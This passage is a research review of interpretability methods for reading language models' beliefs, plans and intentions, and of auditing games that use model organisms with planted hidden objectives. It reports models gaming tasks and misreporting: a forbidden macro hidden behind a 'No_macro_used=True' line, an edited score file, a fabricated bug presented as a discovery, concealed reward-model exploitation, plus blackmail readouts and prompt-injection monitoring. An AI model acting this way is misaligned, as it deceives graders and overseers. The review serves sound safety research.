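Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, present the results of pre-release audits and now draw partly on belief readings. During nine alignment evaluations in the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers steered the model away from the idea that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that on six of the nine, both the NLA and the model's own words had shown little awareness of being tested even before steering. On the other three, both measures fell steadily as the steering grew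 stronger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks for unspoken evaluation awareness in future audits.

The system card of Claude Mythos Preview gives an example involving a belief about grading. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but it used one and added a variable to its script indicating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader that the variable might mislead, though the model never mentioned a grader. Most readers would suspect the same thing from the script alone, so the NLA's descriptions, like any other reading, need to be compared with what can be inferred from the text.

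The J-lens researchers also returned to a case from the system card of Opus 4.5. An auditing program had given the model invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention these results and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. While the model read the results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The researchers conclude that the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it and left the results out for that reason. The list supports the claim that the model recognised the attempt, but the claim about its reason is still a hypothesis. One could test it by removing the directions for "fake" and "injection" and checking whether the model then reports the invented news.

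## Checking what a model intends to do

Auditors would most like to read a model's intentions, because they could then stop a harmful act before the model carries it out. But a word such as "delete" or "deceive" can appear in a readout for several reasons, not only because the model has decided to do it.

### What would make a variable an intention

An auditor should call a recovered variable an intention only if it is present before the model acts, it represents the outcome, and changing it changes both the outcome and the steps towards it.

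Suppose a user tells an AI agent (a model that can run commands) to tidy up a folder, and the auditor's tool outputs "delete". The auditor could test what the word reflects by replacing it inside the model with "archive".

| What "delete" reflects | When it appears | Effect of replacing it with "archive" |
|---|---|---|
| A word the model has read in a file | After the model reads the file, whether or not it deletes anything | The agent's actions stay the same |
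| An act already under way | While or after the model writes the command to delete | Too late to change the command |
| An intention | Before the command, and before the preparations for it | The agent creates an archive folder and moves the files there |

Work on planning in language models has arrived at similar conditions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning for a later word if an internal feature encodes that word and subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning more strictly. They require both forward planning, in which a representation causes the model to produce a particular later word, and backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits into.

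Their examples show why decoding a later word isn't enough to establish that a model planned it. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan to write them. Another model might continue "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so the representation didn't affect the step in between.

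*What's the plan?* (2026) adds that the steps have to help. Let $s$ be the words a model writes on the way to its original goal, and $s'$ the words it writes after researchers have replaced that goal with $g'$. Backward planning succeeds if

$$P(g' \mid s') > P(g' \mid s),$$

so that the new words make the new goal more likely than the old words did. This excludes interventions that change the intermediate words without preparing for anything.

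### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are the standard test because the end of the first line restricts the last word of the second, which the model writes several words later. The work began with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), an Anthropic study that used attribution graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and it already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen recount that changing this representation changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

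Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned this edit into a steering vector and added it only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

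The new last word is weak evidence of a plan, because the added vector may just make the model more likely to write "mouse" wherever a noun fits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this possibility, since the edited description contains the word. The results are also consistent with it. "House", which the edit also inserted, ended the line about as often as "mouse" did, and neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit overrode the rhyme without leading the model to another. The rest of the line hardly changed, and "ferocious" prepares the reader for a mouse no better than "starving" does.

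The researchers also replaced the whole activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse". The choice of layer may therefore explain the modest success with Opus, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider that the plan may be spread over several tokens or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

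*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a J-lens swap on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that comes closer to meeting the third condition. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens listed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Anthropic's researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, the line ended in "morning light". The swap preserved the rhyme and also changed "coming" to "morning", which "light" follows much more naturally.

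This is only one couplet, though, and the earlier word can be explained without planning. Mornings and light are related, so a vector for "light" might make "morning" more likely even if the model had no plan to end on "light". The best test would use an intermediate step that the outcome requires but that is unrelated to it in meaning.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a step of this kind. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant", and "an" has nothing to do with accounting. Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In a related task, the smaller models could work out the correct number but still chose the wrong verb before it, as in "there are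 1 dog".

The researchers used transcoders, separate networks that imitate a model's MLPs with a small number of more readable features. At the last word of the prompt, they found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" on prompts where they had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made the models much more likely to choose "an" on prompts where they had wrongly failed to, and random features did not have this benefit. The effect on prompts that require "a" was close to zero, perhaps because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

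The "accountant" feature might still have raised the score of "an" directly, for example because their vectors point in similar directions. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the feature while holding all the others fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the feature now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including some that promote the article.

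Another objection is that a model may store "an accountant" as one long word, so choosing "an" only begins that word. The researchers answer with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number. A model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a single word, and it used features for the number here too. This is the clearest evidence that a planned word can determine an earlier one, but the plan reaches only one or two words ahead.

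### Many models rhyme without planning the line

On couplets, the same Qwen models showed little backward planning. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. In the larger models, about 40% of the second lines then ended in the new rhyme. That is a reasonable result, because even the best model rhymed only about 60% of the time without intervention.

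They then checked whether the words before the rhyme had helped produce it. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, and had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so $s'$ was no better than $s$ in the inequality above. The attribution graphs suggest that these models write most of the line without regard to its ending, then retrieve the sound they need from the first line when the end is near. In a few couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model did have a feature for a specific word shortly before writing it. Steering with such features in ordinary prose sometimes produced whole phrases such as "in the night", so plans of a few words may be starting to appear.

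Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, and these probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The couplet probes did far better, especially in the largest models. However, they could be picking up the rhyme word that the model has just read, so this result alone does not show that the model planned the next one.

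They therefore replaced the activation at one position with the activation from a couplet that calls for a different rhyme. For example, the original line might end in "fright" and the other in "fear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the activation in all layers.

| Model | Replacement at the last word of the first line | Replacement at the line break |
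|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

At the line break, none of the 11 smaller models exceeded 7%. In every model except Gemma-3-27B, a probe may be able to decode the coming rhyme at the line break, but the model does not use it there. An auditor with a good probe would therefore report a plan that does not influence the line.

In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Replacing the activation at the last word works only up to about layer 30. From there on, replacing the activation at the line break becomes effective, peaking at 63% for a single layer. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads, while random sets of heads had no effect. They leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only after an artificial replacement. The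 last word's loss of influence supports the first possibility, because the model must be getting the rhyme from somewhere else by then. The estimates are rough because they all come from five pairs of prompts.

Even Gemma's result only partly meets the conditions for an intention. Ma and Rui scored the last word but didn't test whether the earlier words led up to it. The state at the line break may also encode only the sound the ending must have, such as a rhyme with "fear", without specifying a word such as "appear".

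*What's the plan?* is more positive about open models. It tested 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found that steering altered both the goal and the words leading to it. According to Ma and Rui's summary, most of these models keep the relevant information at the last word of the first line. Steering there may do little more than change the word that the second line has to rhyme with. That would show that the model uses what it has read, but not that it has chosen an ending in advance.

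### Changing the reason for a choice

In the odd-number experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, the user asks for an odd number but a formula rewards even answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, and this raised the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. The edit didn't name those answers, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the mouse edit. They made the edit at the bracket that closes the formula, where the model seemed to encode the reward most strongly. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions and repeated this ten times with new descriptions. A vector that only promoted the words in the edit might have made the model write about penalties, but every answer was still a number, so the vector more likely changed what the model treated as rewarded.

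A less specific explanation is also possible, which is that a vector for "penalty" makes the model more careful to do what the user asks, whatever the formula rewards. In this task, that also means giving an odd number. To separate the two explanations, the user could ask for an even number while the formula still rewards even numbers. The model should then give some odd answers if the edit reverses how it treats the reward, but only even answers if the edit just makes it more likely to follow the user's request.

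By the conditions above, the edited variable is a belief that contributes to a choice and not yet an intention. It represents which numbers earn a reward, but not which number the model will give. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was still weighing odd and even answers and had committed to neither. An auditor can use such an experiment to learn why a model acts as it does, but would need to find a later variable to tell whether the model has decided.

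Anthropic's J-lens researchers looked for a variable closer to the decision. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task modeled on bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It then told the model to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and to answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens listed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and the model answered A and B respectively. Both prompts mentioned both strategies, so the lens was not just repeating the text.

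The researchers then replaced each prompt's strategy in the activations with the other one. The happy prompt produced B and the sad prompt produced A. An intervention that only damaged the model, or biased it toward one letter, would be unlikely to switch both answers.

However, the last choice was A in both prompts, so "repeat" goes with A and "switch" goes with B. The vector for "switch" could work by promoting the letter B. Testing histories that end in B would settle this, because inserting "switch" should then produce A if the vector represents the strategy. Even then, a one-letter answer has no intermediate steps, so the test can show that the strategy determines the answer but not that it organises a series of actions.

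### Words for deception in real transcripts

Evidence from audits is usually much weaker. When Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro, it put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions suggest that this was a trick to mislead a grader, which would mean the model intended to deceive. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no intervention that tests this interpretation.

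The line is at the top of the script, so the model presumably wrote it before the code that uses the macro. It may have meant to follow the instruction and then failed. To support the charge of deception, a readout would have to show that the model was already going to use a macro before it wrote the line. The auditor could also edit the grader out of the description and steer the model with the difference between the two versions. If the line was there to mislead a grader, the model should then leave it out but still use the macro. The odd-number experiment can't replace this test, because it concerns a different model and a belief about rewards, not an aim to mislead.

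The J-lens researchers describe several similar cases from the audit of Opus 4.6, in which the words appear at different times. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens listed "manipulation" while the model was typing the false values, so the word may only reflect what the model was already doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the deception terms in the rigged calculator case the same way, because the NLA produced them only at the token where the model misreported the result.

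In another case, the model failed to find a bug in operating system code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, then "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggests deception. This timing fits an intention better. But "fake" stayed in the list while the model went back and forth between the fabrication and another honest attempt. The word therefore marks an option the model was considering, and an auditor couldn't use it to predict the model's choice. An auditor could test whether the word influences that choice by replacing "fake" with "real" during this stretch and counting how often the model then goes through with the fabrication.

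### Exposure and commitment

The blackmail scenario shows that an alarming readout can occur without the model acting on it. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the executive's affair, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "scandal". Just before the model replied, the lens listed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The researchers interpret this as the model considering coercion, but the unmodified model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. An auditor who treated these words as an intention would have raised a false alarm every time, although the model held back partly because it recognized that it was in a test.

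*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested monitors on agents that read text from outside sources, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. An agent is exposed if the planted text is in front of it, and committed if it goes on to take the unsafe action. Many monitors are trained to separate unsafe runs from all others, a comparison that mixes exposed but safe runs with runs that contained no attack. In the experiment with a Qwen model, 141 runs were unsafe, 99 were exposed but safe, and 40 contained no attack. A probe trained on the mixed comparison flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action, but it also flagged all 99 exposed but safe runs.

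When exposure and commitment were scored separately, the probe distinguished exposed runs from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00, but among exposed runs it predicted the unsafe action with an AUC of only 0.67. When Sinha trained a probe on exposed runs alone, so that exposure could no longer help it, the AUC for commitment rose to 0.85. The activations therefore contained more information about commitment than the first probe used, and exposure and commitment need to be separated in the training data as well as the test data. What a probe learns from the mixed comparison also depends on the model. With a Mistral model, it learned to predict commitment fairly well but ranked clean runs above exposed ones. With an OLMo model, it learned both distinctions.

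A simple classifier that saw only the words in the agent's context predicted commitment as well as the better probe did (0.86), so the probe's score doesn't show that it reads an intention. The probe may have learned which situations tend to lead this model to misbehave, rather than detecting a decision the model had already made. Sinha's experiments don't change the activations, so they leave open whether the model uses what the probe detects. The agent's own forecast of whether it would comply was much worse, at 0.62.

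NLA descriptions preserved information about whether the model had been exposed to the planted text better than information about whether it had committed to the unsafe action. Even when trained only on exposed runs, a classifier that read the descriptions predicted the unsafe action with an AUC of 0.57, close to chance. The descriptions of two unsafe runs contained made-up details that were in neither the task nor the planted text, and a keyword check classed both as harmless. The AUC rose to 0.70 with three descriptions per activation instead of one, so a single description can miss information about the coming action that another description of the same activation includes.

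## Whether recovered variables help auditors find hidden objectives

When a tool outputs "fake" or "manipulation" during a real incident, nobody has an independent record of what the model intended. In an auditing game, researchers know the answer because they planted an objective or secret in the model, called a model organism. Some auditors then search for it with a reading tool and others without. If auditors find the objective in 30 of 100 games without the tool and 50 of 100 with it (invented numbers), the tool raises the success rate by 20 percentage points for these auditors on these models.

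If auditors score higher with a tool, the tool is useful, but it may not have read a variable the model used. It might have picked up a trace that training left in the activations, added information of its own, or just prompted a good next question. A tool can also read a variable correctly without improving the score, if the auditor ignores the reading or could have found the objective by talking to the model.

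### A model that exploits reward-model biases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model organism that Marks and colleagues introduced in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The organism is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose objective is to do what it believes a reward model would score highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

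The model's training had two stages. The first included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and some are harmful, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Noticing one quirk, such as the chocolate, is not enough for an auditor to win. The auditor has to establish the root cause, which is that the model learned about its quirks as documented errors of reward models.

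The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the paper on this organism. They gave it different combinations of tools, including conversation with the model, an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand.

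| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| All of it | The agent wins more often | No reliable gain |
| Only the text from the first stage | No benefit, because search alone does well | No reliable gain |

Agents that could search only the first-stage text did better than agents that could search everything. The agents seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from later training, so those with the later data mostly searched there. Those without it searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. For them, the NLA was close to a distraction.

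The autoencoder's failure is consistent with an earlier audit of the same organism. In that audit, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the organism's own data and failed with one whose training text lacked the Oxford documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both of their tools on generic text. Their autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

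When an agent succeeded without access to the training data, it typically got the model to show a quirk, ran the NLA over the response, and found a description identifying the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had already seen to the objective behind it. It didn't significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. It used activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two thirds of the way through the model in their other evaluations, and the output of NLAs trained there often mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier research could easily have trained an NLA on that later layer instead.

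### What the NLA's success shows about the model

The NLA's training text didn't contain the Oxford documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, which had learned them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that NLA training brings out what the organism has already learned. This doesn't prevent a developer from using the method in an audit, since the developer always has the suspect model to copy. But the verbalizer could detect traces of a chocolate recipe in the activation and add from its own weights that this is a known reward-model bias. Running the same NLA on activations from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku as it reads the same response would test for this. It would be a version of the control that keeps the text and changes the weights.

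The dependence on layer is some evidence that the NLA read the idea from the activations. An NLA that supplied the connection from memory should be able to do so whenever it recognised a quirk, but the later-layer NLAs recognised quirks without making the connection. Copying the organism also didn't blind the NLA the way training on a secret-keeping model blinded Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles. A plausible reason is that an NLA, unlike an oracle, has to describe whatever helps rebuild the activation.

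The grading somewhat favours the NLA. The rubric from the earlier audit gave too little credit to reports that inferred the model's knowledge from its internals, so the researchers added a clause that counts such evidence. This is reasonable, because an auditor without training data has no documents to cite. But an NLA description that mentions "known reward model biases" can now both suggest the answer and count as evidence for it, and an auditor who can only talk to the model has no comparable evidence.

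Even a correct reading would leave open whether the model uses what it knows about reward models. The second stage trained the behaviours directly, so the model might add chocolate to recipes without using that knowledge. One test is whether the model also shows the five preferences that this stage left out, in which case it is probably drawing on the documents. A more direct test would be to remove the representation of reward-model bias from the activations and check whether the model stops adding chocolate.

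### Secret-keeping models

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on three kinds of model that conceal information. The first is the secret-word model. The second has learned to assume that the user is a man, or that the user is a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an extra instruction in its prompt without revealing it. This instruction is encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The oracle received a single direct question and the activations from the whole prompt.

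The oracle was right 21% of the time on the secret words, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations, and 59% of the time on the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. It was also more accurate than the earlier tools on the user's gender. The earlier tools used up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task, so the oracle is at least much easier to use.

The oracle had less of an advantage over black-box methods. The best of these has the model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks, but on the third an auditor would have done better without looking inside the model.

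The encoded instruction is the closest of these secrets to an intermediate variable, because the model has to work it out from the prompt and it affects the answer. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. That claim is doubtful here, because base64 can be decoded without a key and capable language models can often do it. An oracle that recovered the encoded text might decode it itself, so its score should be compared with that of a text-only guesser.

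### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools on the 56 models of AuditBench. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Allowing ten predictions raises success rates both with and without a tool, so the comparison remains fair.

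| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the next user message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose beginning is already written | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

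In the three most successful versions, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, the tool runs the target model on all of them, and the agent reads the results. The techniques added nothing when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

The white-box tools helped only on the easier models. The five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and tools that had helped elsewhere often lowered success on models with the stronger training against confessing. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools, beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model.

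The lens, the autoencoder and the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, and a secret loyalty to some country may not be active while a model answers a generic question. A tool that sends many varied prompts is more likely to trigger the behaviour. These results therefore don't mean that the activations held less information than the answers. A fairer comparison would apply all three tools to the same varied prompts.

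Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool's output contains good evidence but the agent doesn't benefit. Agents used some tools too little, couldn't distinguish useful evidence from irrelevant output, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A low success rate in a game can therefore be due to a weak auditor or a weak tool, and researchers need to score the tool's output separately to tell which.

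### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning a finished model on data about a single quirk. Minder and colleagues found that such narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are easy to read. They subtracted the original model's average activation from the organism's, and steering with an amplified version of this difference often produced output that revealed the quirk. A harmful objective that developed during ordinary training might leave no such trace, in which case the tools would be less effective than their success in auditing games suggests.

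Researchers have tried to reduce the traces by mixing in unrelated data. General chat made up 90% of the training data for the secret-word and gender models. Minder and colleagues found that mixing makes quirks harder to read, but it isn't obvious that this makes the model organism realistic.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the training method matters, using 61 organisms built from two small open models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism has one of three harmless quirks: it treats false facts about baking cakes as true, favours Italian food, or mentions submarines whenever the topic is military. The researchers used seven training methods for each quirk. Six add the quirk to a finished model. The seventh, which they call integrated, works the quirk into the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a normal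 stage of the model's original training in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, whatever its activations contain. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed the quirk at rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. They also had a language model guess the quirk from ordinary outputs, and they excluded the submarine models trained on documents because those models' ordinary outputs revealed the quirk.

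They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens, mostly to differences between the organism's activations and the original model's. With every tool, the same quirk was usually much easier to read in some versions than in others. No training method consistently produced the easiest version to read across quirks, tools and models, although the integrated versions were often among the hardest. The two lenses had an advantage because the researchers scored the probability of words they already knew to be relevant, whereas for steering and the oracles a language model first had to guess the quirk.

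Another 96 organisms learned their quirk from answers written by another organism or by a model instructed to act out the quirk. These were usually far harder to read. That is unexpected if the original objection is right, because they too are finished models narrowly fine-tuned on example conversations. So narrow training doesn't always leave an easy trace, and how researchers produce the training examples also matters.

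Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, identify a different fault, which is that some organisms are damaged models. Of two cake organisms that show their quirk equally often, one answers ordinary questions normally while the other keeps repeating itself. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge and at 0.61 with the quality of ordinary chat. Unlike a trace from training, which can make a tool look better than it is, damage to an organism can therefore make the logit lens look worse. The correlations don't prove that the damage itself hides the quirk, since the organisms also differ in how researchers trained them.

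As a remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend training with DPO and then moving the organism's weights part of the way back towards the original model's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

Setting $q = 1$ keeps the organism's full behaviour, and $q = 0$ restores the original model. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps the behaviour reliable and the rest of the model nearly intact. The recommendation is not to add chat data by default, because some organisms with such a mixture had lost chat quality.

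A tool's success rate on one collection of model organisms gives an auditor little evidence of how it will perform on a model whose objective arose in another way. The evidence would be more informative if the tool found the same quirk in versions from several training methods, including the integrated one.

### Scoring agents against published answers

An auditing game needs an answer key, and for naturally trained models the only one available is often the conclusions of earlier researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested scoring against such conclusions. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components that earlier studies had found responsible for six simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The agent ran its own experiments to work out what each component does, and GPT-5 checked whether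 its explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the researchers found several reasons to distrust the score.

The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. One study labelled an attention head in a small model a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that rejects the label may be right but get no credit.

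The score also doesn't reflect how the agent reached its answer. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments.

An agent may also know the answer in advance. When the researchers asked Claude about the name-completion task without giving it any data, it listed the responsible heads and their functions from memory. During the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. To test whether it relied on memory, the researchers gradually replaced the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so the agent depended on the evidence. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent filled gaps from memory or that the pattern was still visible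 despite the noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If an agent says that two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. On most of the tasks, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the experts' groupings. But the score tests only the grouping, because two heads can be interchangeable even if the agent's description of what they do is false.

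Guessing could also explain the best-known NLA successes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four of the behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs, such as the replies in Russian and the ignored calculator. They described these behaviours to two older Claude models without giving the causes, and asked for the five best explanations. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared, although they may have known about rhyme planning from earlier work. An NLA that suggests such a cause saves an auditor little effort, because a language model could have suggested it from a description of the behaviour. The auditor still needs a way to tell which of the plausible explanations is true.

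### Predicting what the model would do on a changed prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* scores an explanation by how well it helps someone predict how the model would behave after a change to the prompt. Researchers can check the prediction by making the change. In one example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misreads a function called randomNum(max, min), claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9 when the correct range is 2 to 11. If the parameter names cause the error, renaming them to "a" and "b" should prevent it. Renaming them reduced the errors from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

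The researchers automated this kind of investigation. They sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviours, edit the prompts and measure how often each behaviour still occurred. From these experiments they made claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that Claude chose to test.

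A predictor then read the transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some conditions it could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations, with a limit of five calls. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
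| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target. Neither more tool calls nor better instructions helped Opus.

With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 10% to 16% of claims, usually towards "the edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. In one case, Gemma had copied the Twitch channel name "xqc" from the settings of an unrelated function. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the setting would have no effect. In another, the NLA helped by showing that Gemma's wrong explanation of a piece of code was probably memorised and didn't depend on the surrounding text.

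The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The NLA's outputs included such a link for 0.6% of the claims where it existed. Vaguer hints were more common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001. One would expect this from tools whose training never rewards them for reporting what the model used.

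The same kinds of tool do better in auditing games partly because a planted secret is out of place. An auditor can look for a concept, such as "moon", that is active but not mentioned in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it appears in the readout among many other things from the prompt, and nothing marks it as the cause.

Counterfactual prediction comes closer than an auditing game to testing whether the model uses a recovered value, because the correct answer depends on what changes the output. But the experiments change the prompt (X), not the value inside the model (Z). Renaming the parameters shows that Gemma's answer depends on their names, without showing which internal value carries that influence or whether the NLA named that value. Karvonen and colleagues excluded swaps and steering from this test because a predictor that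 could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

A tool can therefore fail this test even though it reads a used variable correctly, if the transcript already gives the predictor as much information. A predictor can also do well without reading any internal variables. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, and it became about as good as Opus given only the transcript. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, did just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen used access to its own internal state.

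One could test whether a tool shows which variables the model uses by keeping this design but making swaps inside the model instead of editing the prompts. The predictor would see the readout for the spider prompt and predict the model's answer when "spider" is swapped for "ant" at a given layer. It would do the same for prompts that the model answers without using the animal as an intermediate step. The tool would score only if it helped the predictor tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
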